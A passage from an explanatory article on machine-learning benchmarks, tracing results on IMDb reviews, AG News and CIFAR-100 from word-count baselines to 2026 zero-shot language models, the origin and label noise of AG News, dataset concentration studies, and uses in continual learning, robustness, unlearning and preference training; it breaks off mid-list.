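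Wang and Manning beat both results in 2012 without any word vectors. They tested naive Bayes, an SVM and a combination that they called NBSVM, each with single words and then with pairs added:

| Classifier | Single words | Words and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 83.55% | 86.59% |
| SVM | 86.95% | 89.16% |
| NBSVM | 88.29% | 91.22% |

Naive Bayes treats each word as separate evidence. If a reviewer calls a film dull, tedious and boring, the method counts one complaint three times, and such errors add up in long reviews. An SVM can learn that these words tend to occur together. NBSVM multiplies each word or word-pair feature by its naive Bayes weight, then trains an SVM on the results, so the SVM starts with a good indication of which words matter.

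Wang and Manning also found that counting each word only once per review worked slightly better. Under this rule, the made-up review "i love love love love love", from UMass lecture slides, is no more positive than "i love".

Adding word pairs improved every classifier by two to three points. On three tasks of sorting messages by topic, pairs never added more than 1.2 points and sometimes lowered the score. The opinion a word expresses can depend on the word before it, whereas a single keyword is often enough to identify a topic.

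The result held up when the GitHub user mesnilgr reran the method in *nbsvm*, getting 91.55% with word pairs and 91.82% with three-word sequences. Training took about two minutes. According to Stanford's *Baselines and Bigrams* page, at least two other papers from 2012 reported results on the same group of datasets that were no better than those of a linear classifier with word pairs.

More complex methods took years to become clearly more accurate than simple ones. *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (2014) notes that word counts are difficult to improve on for long documents, though later checks rejected that paper's own IMDb score. In 2017, CoVe, a method that reuses word vectors from a network trained to translate, reached 91.8% accuracy, the same as the rerun of the 2012 baseline. Two methods from 2016 had already reached 94.1%.

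Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, list these results and report an error rate of 4.6% for their own method, ULMFiT. It showed that a pretrained language model could work for text as pretraining on ImageNet did for photographs. The training has three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, which contain 103 million words.
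2. It continues the same exercise on film reviews. This stage needs no labels.
3. Howard and Ruder add a small classifier on top and train it on the labelled reviews. At first they adjust only the last layer of the language model, then one more layer at a time.

The third stage is gradual so that the model doesn't lose what it learned earlier. For the same reason, Howard and Ruder adjust the lower layers less, dividing the step size by 2.6 from each layer to the one below.

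Howard and Ruder got the 4.6% error rate by averaging the predictions of two models, one that processes the text forwards and one that processes it backwards. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) notes that the forward model alone had an error rate of 5.2%. It also reports somewhat worse results from rerunning the published code.

ULMFiT's more important advantage was that it needed few labels. With only 100 labelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on 1,000. When it also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on 10,000 labelled reviews. Much of this benefit is not visible in the full IMDb benchmark, where every method has 25,000 labelled reviews to train on.

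*XLNet* (Yang, Dai et al., 2019) lowered the error rate to 3.20%, compared with 4.51% for BERT, Google's 2018 language model. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, each separately from the others. If "New" and "York" are both hidden in "New York is a city", it cannot use one to predict the other. XLNet predicts words one after another in varying orders, so it can use "New" to predict "York".

It is unclear how much this helped on the IMDb reviews, because XLNet was also trained on far more text than BERT. Its pretraining data came to about 158 gigabytes, including the 13 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles used for BERT. Yang and colleagues also trained a version on BERT's data alone, which beat BERT on several other tests, but they reported no IMDb result for it.

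### Fine-tuned and zero-shot models in 2025 and 2026

The table brings together the main results, including two recent studies that tested language models on part of the test set.

| Year | Method | Use of labelled reviews | Test reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Word vectors and word counts | Training | 25,000 | 88.89% |
| 2012 | NBSVM with pairs | Training | 25,000 | 91.22% |
| 2018 | ULMFiT, two models | Fine-tuning | 25,000 | 95.4% |
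| 2019 | XLNet | Fine-tuning | 25,000 | 96.80% |
| 2026 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuning | 12,500 | 94.84% |
| 2026 | GPT-4o | None | 12,500 | 96.11% |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 12,500 | 96.45% |
| 2026 | GPT-5-chat | None | 10,000 | 96.26% |

NBSVM, the linear baseline of 2012, was already close to the top accuracy, and seven more years of research, up to XLNet, added 5.6 points. The progress looks larger when measured in errors, since NBSVM misclassified about 2,195 of the 25,000 test reviews and XLNet about 800, a reduction of 64%. Both descriptions are accurate, but a paper that reported only the reduction in errors would give a poor idea of how well a two-minute method can do.

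*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with zero-shot ones, using half of the official test set for validation and the other half for scoring. The best fine-tuned model, RoBERTa, was 1.6 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding a few labelled examples to Claude's prompt raised its score only from 96.45% to 96.48%.

At January 2026 prices, Valdes Gonzalez estimated that classifying a million reviews would cost about $33 with RoBERTa and $1,175 with Claude, which was more accurate. The estimates exclude the cost of obtaining 25,000 labelled reviews. That cost is close to zero for film reviews that come with star ratings, but labelling other kinds of text could be expensive.

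Turkmen and colleagues tested twelve language models zero-shot on 10,000 randomly chosen test reviews, half of them positive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again came first, with 96.39%. Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), came last with 91.81%, almost the same score as the rerun word-count baseline. On this dataset, training on good labels can evidently make up for a large gap in general language ability.

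GPT-4o scored 96.11% in Valdes Gonzalez's test and 94.49% in Turkmen and colleagues' test, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of reviews. A likely cause is Turkmen and colleagues' instruction to answer "positive" if the review was positive and "negative" otherwise, which may push mixed reviews towards "negative". Differences in the model's version or settings could also contribute.

None of these zero-shot scores is higher than XLNet's from 2019, though the best is close enough that the difference could be due to chance. The language models may also have seen the test reviews during pretraining. *Poodle* (2025) raises this possibility for its own result, a language model's score of 93.7% on 5,000 IMDb reviews.

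The remaining mistakes are largely the same from one model to the next. Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average correlation of 0.90 between the errors of different models, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. Combining models therefore lowered the error rate only slightly in these trials, from 3.51% for the best single model to 3.27% for the best combination, which used six models. Turkmen and colleagues attribute the shared mistakes partly to sarcastic and satirical reviews whose real opinion is unclear from the text. The star ratings of those reviews may reflect opinions that the text does not express.

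## AG News: news items in four topics

AG News tests topic classification. The classifier has to assign each news item to one of four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech (science and technology). On the IMDb reviews, it has to work out whether the writer approves. Papers sometimes confuse the two tasks. For example, *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) includes AG News in a table of "sentiment datasets", although an item's class doesn't depend on the writer's opinion.

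The items are short, averaging about 232 characters including the title, according to *Text Understanding from Scratch* (Zhang and LeCun, 2015), an early version of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The average IMDb review is much longer, at about 230 words.

### The search engine behind the collection

"AG" stands for Antonio Gulli, who worked on a news search engine called ComeToMyHead at the University of Pisa. From July 2004 the engine gathered items from about 2,000 online news sources, largely through RSS and Atom feeds, which are machine-readable lists of a website's new articles. A feed usually supplies a headline and a sentence or two of description. The database fields listed on the University of Pisa's *AG corpus of news articles* page include title, description, category, source and date, but not the full article.

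Reported sizes for the collection differ. Zhang and colleagues counted 496,835 categorised articles. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "ag_news"* gives a figure of more than a million, and TensorFlow's catalogue repeats the same text.

The two figures probably cover different periods. The million refers to more than a year of collecting. Gulli (2005), in *The Anatomy of a News Search Engine*, gives counts for three months that add up to 480,094, close to the number in the 2015 paper. The counts for the four classes are close too:

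| Class | Gulli's three-month count | Items available to Zhang and LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| World | 80,323 | 81,456 |
| Sports | 62,672 | 62,163 |
| Business | 57,079 | 56,656 |
| Sci/Tech | 40,368 | 41,194 |

The benchmark therefore seems to come from a few months of news in the second half of 2004. Its items include reports on events from that period, such as the presidential race between Bush and Kerry, the Beslan school siege and the Boston Red Sox's World Series win.

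### How the benchmark was cut from it

Del Corso, Gullí and Romani (2005) report in *Ranking a Stream of News* that the engine had 13 categories. Zhang and colleagues write that they took the four largest, but in Gulli's counts Top News (88,189 items) and Entertainment (71,865) were both larger than Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Top News is not a topic, which would be a good reason to skip it, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain why Entertainment is missing. The file they downloaded may have had different totals for those two categories.

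AG News contains 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items from each of its four classes, chosen at random, with only the title and description kept. This sample used 77% of the available Sci/Tech items but only 39% of the World items, so the equal class sizes do not reflect how common each topic was in the feeds.

A random draw also doesn't keep reports of the same event in the same set. News sites often reprint agency stories, and one list of top stories in Del Corso and colleagues includes the headline "Israeli Airstrike Kills Hamas Militant" from both RedNova and Yahoo. One copy of such a story can end up in the training set and another in the test set. The IMDb dataset has a rule to keep reviews of the same film from appearing in both sets, but AG News has no such rule for events.

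Researchers don't always give their models the same text. Hugging Face's version of the dataset joins the title and description into one field. TensorFlow's version keeps them separate, and its ready-made pairs of inputs and labels include only the description. A classifier trained on those pairs doesn't get the headlines, which makes the task harder.

### Where the labels came from

The labels are the categories in Gulli's search engine, and nobody labelled the items specifically for the benchmark. According to Gulli, a "relatively large" part of the feeds came with a category from the news source, such as the sports section of a newspaper. The engine kept that category and used the item to train a naive Bayes classifier, the word-counting method also used on the IMDb reviews. The classifier assigned categories to items that arrived without one.

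That paper calls the engine Velthune. Velthune has the same web address as ComeToMyHead and almost the same categories, so the two names almost certainly refer to one system. If so, some of the labels in AG News are the predictions of a simple classifier from 2004. A new model that predicts a different label is marked wrong even when the old classifier was wrong. Methods based on word counts might also have a slight advantage, since they would tend to repeat the old classifier's mistakes.

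The number of labels of this kind is unknown because the database stores the category without its origin. Hugging Face's card leaves the sections on the annotation process and the annotators empty. The card is not very reliable in other respects either, since its example training item is about a new iPad, a product that Apple did not launch until 2010.

The categories also overlap. Some of the engine's 13 categories describe a subject (Health), some describe a place (Europe), and one describes a story's prominence (Top News). Del Corso and colleagues identify each stored article by its web address, source and category together, so the same article can appear under two categories, although each item in the benchmark has exactly one.

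One item reports a sharp fall in the third-quarter profit of AU Optronics, a Taiwanese maker of flat screens. It could fit Business or Sci/Tech, or even World, since a newspaper in London or New York might run it as foreign news. Other items in Hugging Face's sample are also hard to assign to a single topic. In one, Bush and Kerry congratulate the Red Sox, and in another, a games company plans a violent football video game.

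*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) treats such overlaps as normal. It used language models to judge explanations of a classifier's predictions on AG News, with instructions to accept a concept that fitted the predicted topic even if it also fitted others. The benchmark's own scoring accepts only the topic assigned to each item. NoisyAG-News, a later dataset, records the labels people chose when they classified items again.

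### Leftover markup and agency names

The text contains leftover character codes from the web pages and feeds it came from. HTML can represent an apostrophe as "&#39;", for example. Many of these codes remain in the dataset without their ampersands, so an apostrophe can appear as "#39;".

| Leftover text | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `#39;` | Apostrophe | `Ballmer #39;s Asian IP warning` |
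| `quot;` | Quotation mark | `its new quot;mini quot; retail store` |
| `amp;` | The sign "&" | `China Petroleum amp; Chemical Corp.` |
| `#36;` | Dollar sign | `#36;816M Tax Refund` |
| `<b>...</b>` | Bold dots where a title breaks off | `US chess champ since Bobby <b>...</b>` |
| `\` | Apparently a line break | `hopes to\cash in` |

Many items also include the name of the news agency that supplied them, often in both the title and the description. For example, the title can end in "(Reuters)" and the description begin with "Reuters -". AP and AFP items follow the same pattern.

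A model can use these remains as clues because they hint at which feed an item came from. In the lists of top stories in Del Corso and colleagues, every headline that ends in "(AP)" came from a Yahoo section such as Yahoo World or Yahoo Sports. AP reports on all four topics, so its name alone does little to identify an item's topic. A specialist source's name is more useful. For example, one item about the computer maker Gateway carries the name NewsFactor, a technology news service, and a model could learn to label items with that name "Sci/Tech".

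Such an answer would often be correct on the test set, which comes from the same feeds, but news from other sources would lack the clue. Zhang and colleagues do not mention removing codes or agency names. A researcher could measure how much models gain from them by deleting them from the training and test sets, training again and comparing the scores.

### Word counts against character networks

Zhang and colleagues built AG News and seven other datasets to show that a neural network could classify text from its characters alone, without being told where words begin and end or what they mean. Such a method could work in many languages and might cope well with misspellings.

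The researchers used convolutional networks, which need many training examples. They told reviewers that few suitable collections were freely available, in a reply published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper. RCV1, a large collection of news stories, was usually split into about 20,000 stories for training and nearly 780,000 for testing. Several reviewers objected that without an established benchmark, the new method could not be compared with the best published results. One added that the researchers had not tuned the settings of the competing models. The researchers replied that full tuning would have taken too much computation.

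Their word-count baseline uses 500,000 sequences of up to five words. For each item, it gives every sequence a weighted count, known as TF-IDF:

x = c × log(N / n)

Here c is how often the sequence occurs in the item, N is the number of training items and n is the number of training items that contain the sequence. Suppose "the" occurs in 100,000 of the 120,000 training items and "quarterly profit" in 600. Each occurrence of "the" then counts for log(1.2), or 0.18, and each occurrence of "quarterly profit" for log(200), or 5.3. A linear classifier uses these values to choose the topic.

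The character network works in four steps:

1. It turns each character into a list of 70 numbers, one for every character in its alphabet. The matching number is 1 and the rest are 0. Spaces and unknown characters become all zeros.
2. It takes up to 1,014 characters. An average AG News item fills less than a quarter of that space.
3. Six convolutional layers slide filters along the text. Those in the first layer cover seven neighbouring characters at a time, enough for a short word or part of a longer one. After three of the six layers, the network keeps only the largest of every three neighbouring values, which shortens the text from 1,014 positions to 34.
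4. Three further layers combine what remains into a score for each topic.

The large version has 1,024 filters in each convolutional layer. One pass through the AG News training set took it about three hours on a graphics processor.

The table compares the error rates of the two methods on all eight datasets:

| Dataset | Training items | Weighted word sequences | Large character network |
|---|---|---|---|
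| AG News | 120,000 | 7.64% | 12.82% |
| Sogou News (Chinese) | 450,000 | 2.81% | 4.88% |
| DBpedia (types of Wikipedia article) | 560,000 | 1.31% | 1.73% |
| Yelp reviews, two classes | 560,000 | 4.56% | 5.89% |
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 650,000 | 45.20% | 39.62% |
| Yahoo Answers | 1,400,000 | 31.49% | 29.55% |
| Amazon reviews, five classes | 3,000,000 | 47.56% | 41.31% |
| Amazon reviews, two classes | 3,600,000 | 8.46% | 5.51% |

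On AG News, the smallest of the eight datasets, the character network misclassified about 970 test items and the model based on word counts about 580. Zhang and colleagues concluded that simple methods remain strong with up to several hundred thousand examples, and that character networks start to do better only with several million.

The results broadly support this. The exception is the five-class Yelp reviews, where the character network already led with 650,000 training items. The results on Yahoo Answers were close. Weighted counts of single words had an error rate of 28.96%, slightly better than the network in the table. A version of the network trained on extra copies of the texts, with some words replaced by synonyms, beat the word counts by only 0.16 percentage points.

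The datasets also differ in more than size. The two Yelp tasks are almost equally large and use reviews from the same website, yet the word sequences gave better results on one and the network on the other. Training both methods on increasingly large parts of a single dataset would have tested the effect of size more cleanly.

The early version of the paper by Zhang and LeCun contains better evidence that AG News was too small for this network. The network classified 99.44% of the training items correctly but only 87.18% of the test items, so it had largely memorised the training set. Replacing words with synonyms raised the large network's error rate from 12.82% to 13.39%.

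Keeping capital letters helped. The main version treats "Apple" and "apple" as the same word, while a version that distinguished them had an error rate of 9.85%. On several of the other datasets, the distinction made little difference or made results worse. Capitals may be more useful in news items, which contain many names.

The early version also shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. Its baseline counted only the 5,000 most frequent words and reached 86.69% accuracy, so the character network, at 87.18%, appeared to be half a point better. In the new version of the paper seven months later, the network's accuracy was the same, but the baseline's had risen to 92.36%. Most of that rise came from a larger vocabulary and from counting word sequences. TF-IDF weighting raised the accuracy of the sequence counts only from 92.04% to 92.36%.

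### Scores since 2015

The 2015 word-count baseline was hard to beat. In 2016, Joulin and colleagues at Facebook introduced fastText, which represents every word and word pair by ten numbers, averages them over the item and passes the result to a linear classifier. It classified 92.5% of test items correctly, about ten items more than the baseline. Two newer character-level networks scored 91.4% and 91.3%. A training pass took fastText one second on an ordinary processor, while the second of those networks needed 24 to 51 minutes on a graphics processor, depending on its depth.

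Joulin and colleagues questioned whether such simple tasks were suitable for evaluating deep networks. A year later, *End-to-End Multi-View Networks for Text Classification* (2017) still listed the 2015 result from word counts as the best earlier one on AG News.

Clearer gains came from networks that take words as input, and then from pretrained language models. Yang and colleagues list error rates of 6.57% for a word-level convolutional network and 6.87% for a deeper one. The deeper network did better on the much larger Yelp and Amazon datasets, which again suggests that AG News has too few examples for the extra depth to help. ULMFiT lowered the error rate to 5.01%, and XLNet lowered it to 4.45% in 2019.

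| Year | Method | Use of labelled items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Large character network | Training | 87.18% |
| 2015 | Weighted word sequences | Training | 92.36% |
| 2016 | fastText with word pairs | Training | 92.5% |
| 2018 | ULMFiT | Fine-tuning | 94.99% |
| 2019 | XLNet | Fine-tuning | 95.55% |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 with CARP | Examples in the prompt | 96.40% |
| 2026 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuning | 94.62% |
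| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 91.36% |
| 2026 | GPT-4o | None | 88.00% |

XLNet misclassifies about 240 fewer of the 7,600 test items than the 2015 baseline, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. It misclassifies only 38 fewer than the best earlier method in Yang and colleagues' list, which had an error rate of 4.95%. A difference that small could be due to chance if the two results are independent.

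The highest score in the table comes from CARP, a way of prompting a language model. In *Text Classification via Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 lists clues in the text, such as keywords and tone, then reasons from them to choose a class. The reported 96.40% was 0.72 points above the previous best. According to *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022), a review that was later updated, the result is not zero-shot, because the best version of CARP adds 16 examples to the prompt. RoBERTa helps to select these examples, and the final class is a majority vote over several runs. CARP therefore uses two models and many calls to the larger one, but scores only four points higher than the word counts of 2015.

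No result from 2025 or 2026 in these comparisons is higher than CARP's 96.40%, which *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) still cites. In April 2026, Wizwand, a website that collects published scores, listed 95.58% as the best accuracy for topic classification on AG News, so its list evidently omits CARP. Results on AG News were also published for a 2023 classifier built on the file compressor gzip, but researchers who later checked them rejected the scoring method.

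The 2026 scores in the table come from Valdes Gonzalez, who used half of the test set (3,800 items). BERT scored 94.42% and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 94.11%, so the choice among the three fine-tuned models made little difference to the score.

The zero-shot models did much worse on AG News than on the IMDb reviews, where they had beaten RoBERTa. GPT-4o scored more than four points below the 2015 word-count model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored one point below it, a difference that could be due to chance with so few test items. Both models' pretraining data may also have included AG News items, which would tend to raise their scores.

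Valdes Gonzalez attributes the gap to a mismatch between prompting and the fixed boundaries of the four topics. Given the origin of the labels, a more specific reason may be that borderline cases depend on the conventions of particular feeds in 2004 and on Gulli's classifier, and only the fine-tuned models had a chance to learn these patterns. Adding a few examples to the prompt in the same test did not make up for this, raising GPT-4o's accuracy only to 89.68% and lowering Claude's to 90.59%.

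## Why researchers keep choosing these datasets

Despite the doubts Joulin and colleagues raised in 2016, researchers kept using AG News, along with CIFAR-100 and the IMDb reviews. They did so partly because all three datasets are small, free and ready to load, and partly because other researchers expect familiar datasets and need them for comparison.

### Small files and ready-made loaders

All three datasets fit easily on any laptop. TensorFlow's catalogue lists download sizes of 161 megabytes for CIFAR-100, 80 megabytes for the IMDb reviews and 11 megabytes for AG News.

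Training is quick too. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), one training run on a machine with two older graphics processors took roughly eight hours for ImageNet, half an hour for CIFAR-10 and less than 20 minutes for AG News. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs as CIFAR-10, at the same size, so it should take about as long. A researcher can therefore test an idea on it, change something and test it again the same day.

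The standard software libraries remove most of the remaining work. In Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, one line, `keras.datasets.cifar100.load_data()`, downloads the photographs and returns them divided into training and test sets. According to Keras' *CIFAR100 small images classification dataset*, the function supplies the 100 fine labels unless the user asks for the 20 coarse ones, so newcomers get the same version of the task as everyone else. The Keras documentation describes these collections as "toy datasets" for debugging and simple code examples, and refers users to TensorFlow's catalogue for larger and more useful ones.

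A loader also keeps the split fixed. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.ag_news* records the expected number of lines in the two AG News files (120,000 and 7,600) and a checksum for each, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file is altered. This makes it likely that different groups are testing on identical items. The drawback is that a copy with corrected labels would not match the checksum either.

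### Earlier papers, reviewers and leaderboards

Researchers can compare a new method with published results on a familiar dataset and reuse settings that others have worked out. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and notes that they are often used in work on machine unlearning. It also takes its training settings from earlier work. With a new dataset, the researchers would have had to find good settings for every competing method themselves, and readers might have suspected them of tuning their own method more carefully.

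Reviewers add to the pressure. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) expect every machine-learning researcher to face the complaint that "the method was not evaluated on X or Y dataset" eventually. Authors learn to make safe choices. As an example, they looked up papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that all of them reported results on GLUE, a popular set of language tasks. Reviewers did not necessarily cause this uniformity, since the researchers may have wanted the comparison anyway. The reviewers of the paper that introduced AG News did object that the paper lacked an established benchmark, and AG News later became one.

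Public leaderboards made the habit visible. The best known was Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code and ranked published scores on each dataset. Meta shut it down in July 2025. *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), a page by Codesota, one of the sites competing to replace it, reports that the old address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face and that the leaderboards are gone. The data survives as an archive that nobody updates. Coursera, an online-course company, says the site had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, but this must be an early count, because researchers found over 60,000 papers there in 2021.

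No single site has replaced Papers with Code, and the alternatives list different results. Wizwand gives 91.1% as the best test accuracy for image classification on CIFAR-100, five points below the 2020 result that OpenCodePapers ranks first. In June 2026 Niels, an engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote that he was rebuilding Papers with Code using AI agents that read papers and generate the leaderboards, while he checked the results himself. The three datasets have remained popular without the site, and TensorFlow's catalogue entries for all of them still refer readers to it.

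### How few datasets dominate

The largest study of these habits, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), used records downloaded from Papers with Code in June 2021. The records covered 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers that used them. Koch and colleagues removed doubtful entries, which left 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets, divided among 133 tasks such as image generation and sentiment analysis.

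For each task, they measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. The sum covers every pair of datasets, counted in both directions. Because the formula gives values too low when n is small, Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1). A value of 0 means papers use all the datasets equally often, and 1 means they use only one.

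Suppose a task has four datasets, one with 70 uses and three with 10 each. The absolute differences between all ordered pairs add up to 360, and 2n²x̄ is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, so the Gini coefficient is 360/800 = 0.45. Multiplying by 4/3 to correct for the small number of datasets raises it to 0.60, which was also the median for real tasks in 2020. Between 2015 and 2020, the coefficient rose by an estimated 0.113 after allowing for each task's size and age.

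Concentration was even greater among the institutions that had created the datasets, twelve of which accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses. Koch and colleagues see a risk in a few wealthy companies and universities influencing which problems the whole field works on. They also give innocent explanations, that a benchmark is only useful if many people adopt it and that large collections are expensive to make.

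Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks. In at least half of the computer-vision tasks, at least 71.9% of the papers' dataset choices were borrowed. Only 7.49% of the papers on image generation tested on a dataset designed for it. In language research, the corresponding figure for borrowing was below 27.4%, and concentration rose more slowly. Koch and colleagues suggest that text datasets may be easier to make. AG News would fit that explanation, since nobody had to label its items by hand for the benchmark.

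The study relies on a website that volunteers contributed to, and its coverage favoured recent papers. But a similar pattern appears in a field with very different data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 73 papers on methods for classifying tables of data in which one class is rare. The papers used 775 datasets, 552 of which appeared in a single paper, while ecoli, a small biological dataset, appeared in 29. Researchers in that field evidently favour small datasets too, since half of the entries that gave a size had 800 or fewer examples.

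### How the choice of datasets changes the winner

Researchers' choice of datasets would matter little if every good method did well on all of them. Dehghani and colleagues tested whether the choice matters by recalculating the rankings of methods after leaving some tasks out of existing collections.

One study took the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and ranked the models on each of the 70 possible choices of four tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the choice. The order of the top three was even less stable, and nearly 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another. Many of the models were variants of one basic design, so some of the changes in ranking may reflect chance differences between nearly equal scores.

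CIFAR-100 is part of the next collection, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, whose 19 tasks range from classifying ordinary photographs to finding tumours in medical images and estimating the distance to a car. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models on each task and compared each ranking with the overall one using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was about 0.60, so a typical task reversed about one pair in five, or about 100 of the 496 pairs. On some tasks the correlation was negative, meaning that the models with the best overall scores tended to do worse than the others.

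Long Range Arena, a test of models that process long inputs, also has no single winner across its tasks. Its text task uses IMDb reviews, fed to the model one character code at a time, and its image task uses CIFAR-10 photographs, fed in as a long row of pixels. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list separately, and it was outside the top three on the text and image tasks.

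A method can therefore owe its reputation partly to the datasets that happened to be standard when it appeared. Abandoning standard datasets would not solve the problem, because authors could then choose whichever test suited their method. Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, has no agreed test, and Dehghani and colleagues found that researchers there divide the same data differently and report different measures. In one example, changing the measure reversed the ranking of two groups of methods.

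### From records to small experiments

Research has partly moved on to other benchmarks. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) used language models to analyse more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. In those papers, use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, while use of mathematical and general reasoning tests rose sharply from 2023.

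Researchers now also use CIFAR-100 and AG News for tasks other than ordinary classification. Of 25 CIFAR-100 entries on Wizwand's list, only four are for ordinary classification of the original photographs. Eight are for classifying unbalanced versions, in which some classes have far fewer training examples than others, and five involve learning in stages. Wizwand's AG News list includes detecting texts altered to fool a classifier and determining whether a particular item was in a model's training data. In such experiments, researchers use the dataset because it is convenient, and they care more about the effect of changing one part of the training than about achieving the highest accuracy.

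### Learning classes in sequence

A photo app may need to recognise a new product without retraining on everything it has learned. To imitate this, researchers divide CIFAR-100's classes into groups, often ten groups of ten. The model trains on the first group, then on the second without most or all of the earlier photographs, and so on. After each stage, it has to classify test photographs from every class so far.

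Training on new classes changes the weights the model uses to recognize old ones. In the worst case, the model gets every photograph from the latest group right and all the others wrong, so its accuracy falls from 100% after the first stage to 50% after the second, 33% after the third and 10% after the last. To prevent this, some methods keep a few old photographs to train on again, and others limit how much the weights that mattered most for earlier classes can change. Another approach freezes a pretrained model and trains only small additions to it.

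Scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. The forgetful model above would score 10% by its final accuracy but 29% by its average over all ten stages. Scores also depend on whether the model must choose among all 100 classes or is told which group of ten a photograph belongs to. Wizwand lists best results of 56.3% and 78.3% for two versions of the ten-stage test, and an average accuracy of 94.76% for another sequential test. The last figure is about what a good pretrained model scores after fine-tuning on all 100 classes at once. It does not necessarily mean that forgetting is solved, because the average includes the early stages, when there are few classes to confuse.

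### Resistance to small changes in images

Someone who knows a classifier's weights can often make it fail by changing a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers usually set a limit, ε, on how much each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR photograph may change. A common limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255 that digital pictures use. The simplest attack works out how each number affects the loss L and moves them all in the direction that raises it:

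x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original photograph, x′ is the altered one, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each number. Stronger attacks repeat this in many small steps. The usual defence is to train the model on altered photographs as well. Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Wizwand lists a robust accuracy of 45.7% for one test on CIFAR-100, about half the accuracy of good models on unaltered photographs.

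A network that survives one attack may still fail against a better one. Certified methods therefore try to prove that no permitted change to a photograph can alter the prediction. They calculate limits on the network's output for all permitted versions of the photograph at once, and count the photograph as safe only if the correct class scores highest for every version. The true share of robust photographs lies between the share with such a proof and the share that survive the best known attack.

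Proving that a classifier resists attacks takes a lot of computation, which is a strong reason to use small images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trained certified models using networks that already resisted attacks. On a single graphics processor, training took about five hours for CIFAR-10 and four days for a 64×64-pixel version of ImageNet. Checking the test images took less than eight hours for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and about twelve days for the reduced ImageNet.

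### Removing the influence of training data

Privacy law may require a company to delete a person's data, but a model trained on that data may still retain traces of it. The reliable solution is to retrain the model without the data, which takes too much computation for a large model. Researchers in machine unlearning look for a way to change the existing model with less computation, so that it behaves as if it had never had the data. On CIFAR-100, they can also do the full retraining, so they can check the altered model against the retrained one.

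*FaLW* (2026) includes a test of this kind on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, where the model had to forget a random 10% of its training photographs. The table shows accuracy on three groups of photographs:

| Method | Forgotten | Kept | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 64.82% | 99.95% | 64.24% |
| Further training on the kept photographs | 96.27% | 99.92% | 70.30% |
| Random labels for the forgotten photographs | 31.07% | 97.52% | 62.22% |
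| Training in reverse on the forgotten photographs | 95.22% | 96.66% | 68.83% |

A model retrained without the forgotten photographs still classifies 64.82% of them correctly, about the same as in the test set, because it has learned from similar ones. A perfect method for forgetting them would therefore reach about that accuracy, not zero. Further training barely makes the model forget. Random labels make accuracy unusually low, which could reveal which photographs someone wanted to remove.

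Forgetting a whole class is different, because a model that was never trained on a class cannot predict it. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), the random-label method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but accuracy on the remaining classes was 70.97%, compared with 78.30% after full retraining.

Krizhevsky's superclasses help show where such damage occurs. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) made a model forget "aquarium fish" and measured the effect separately on the other four kinds of fish and on the 95 unrelated classes. Four existing methods removed the class but also lowered accuracy on the remaining classes, especially the other fish. The paper's method avoided most of this damage while reducing accuracy on the training photographs of aquarium fish to 0%.

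### Steering text towards positive sentiment

Researchers also use the IMDb reviews to test models that generate text. Rafailov and colleagues did so in 2023 when they introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of texts where one is preferred over the other. In their test, the model receives the first few words of a film review and has to continue it in a positive tone.

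The experiment had four steps:

1. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, on IMDb reviews so that it could write in their style.
2. The model wrote several continuations for each opening.
3. A separate sentiment classifier scored the continuations. In each pair, the more positive one became the preferred text.
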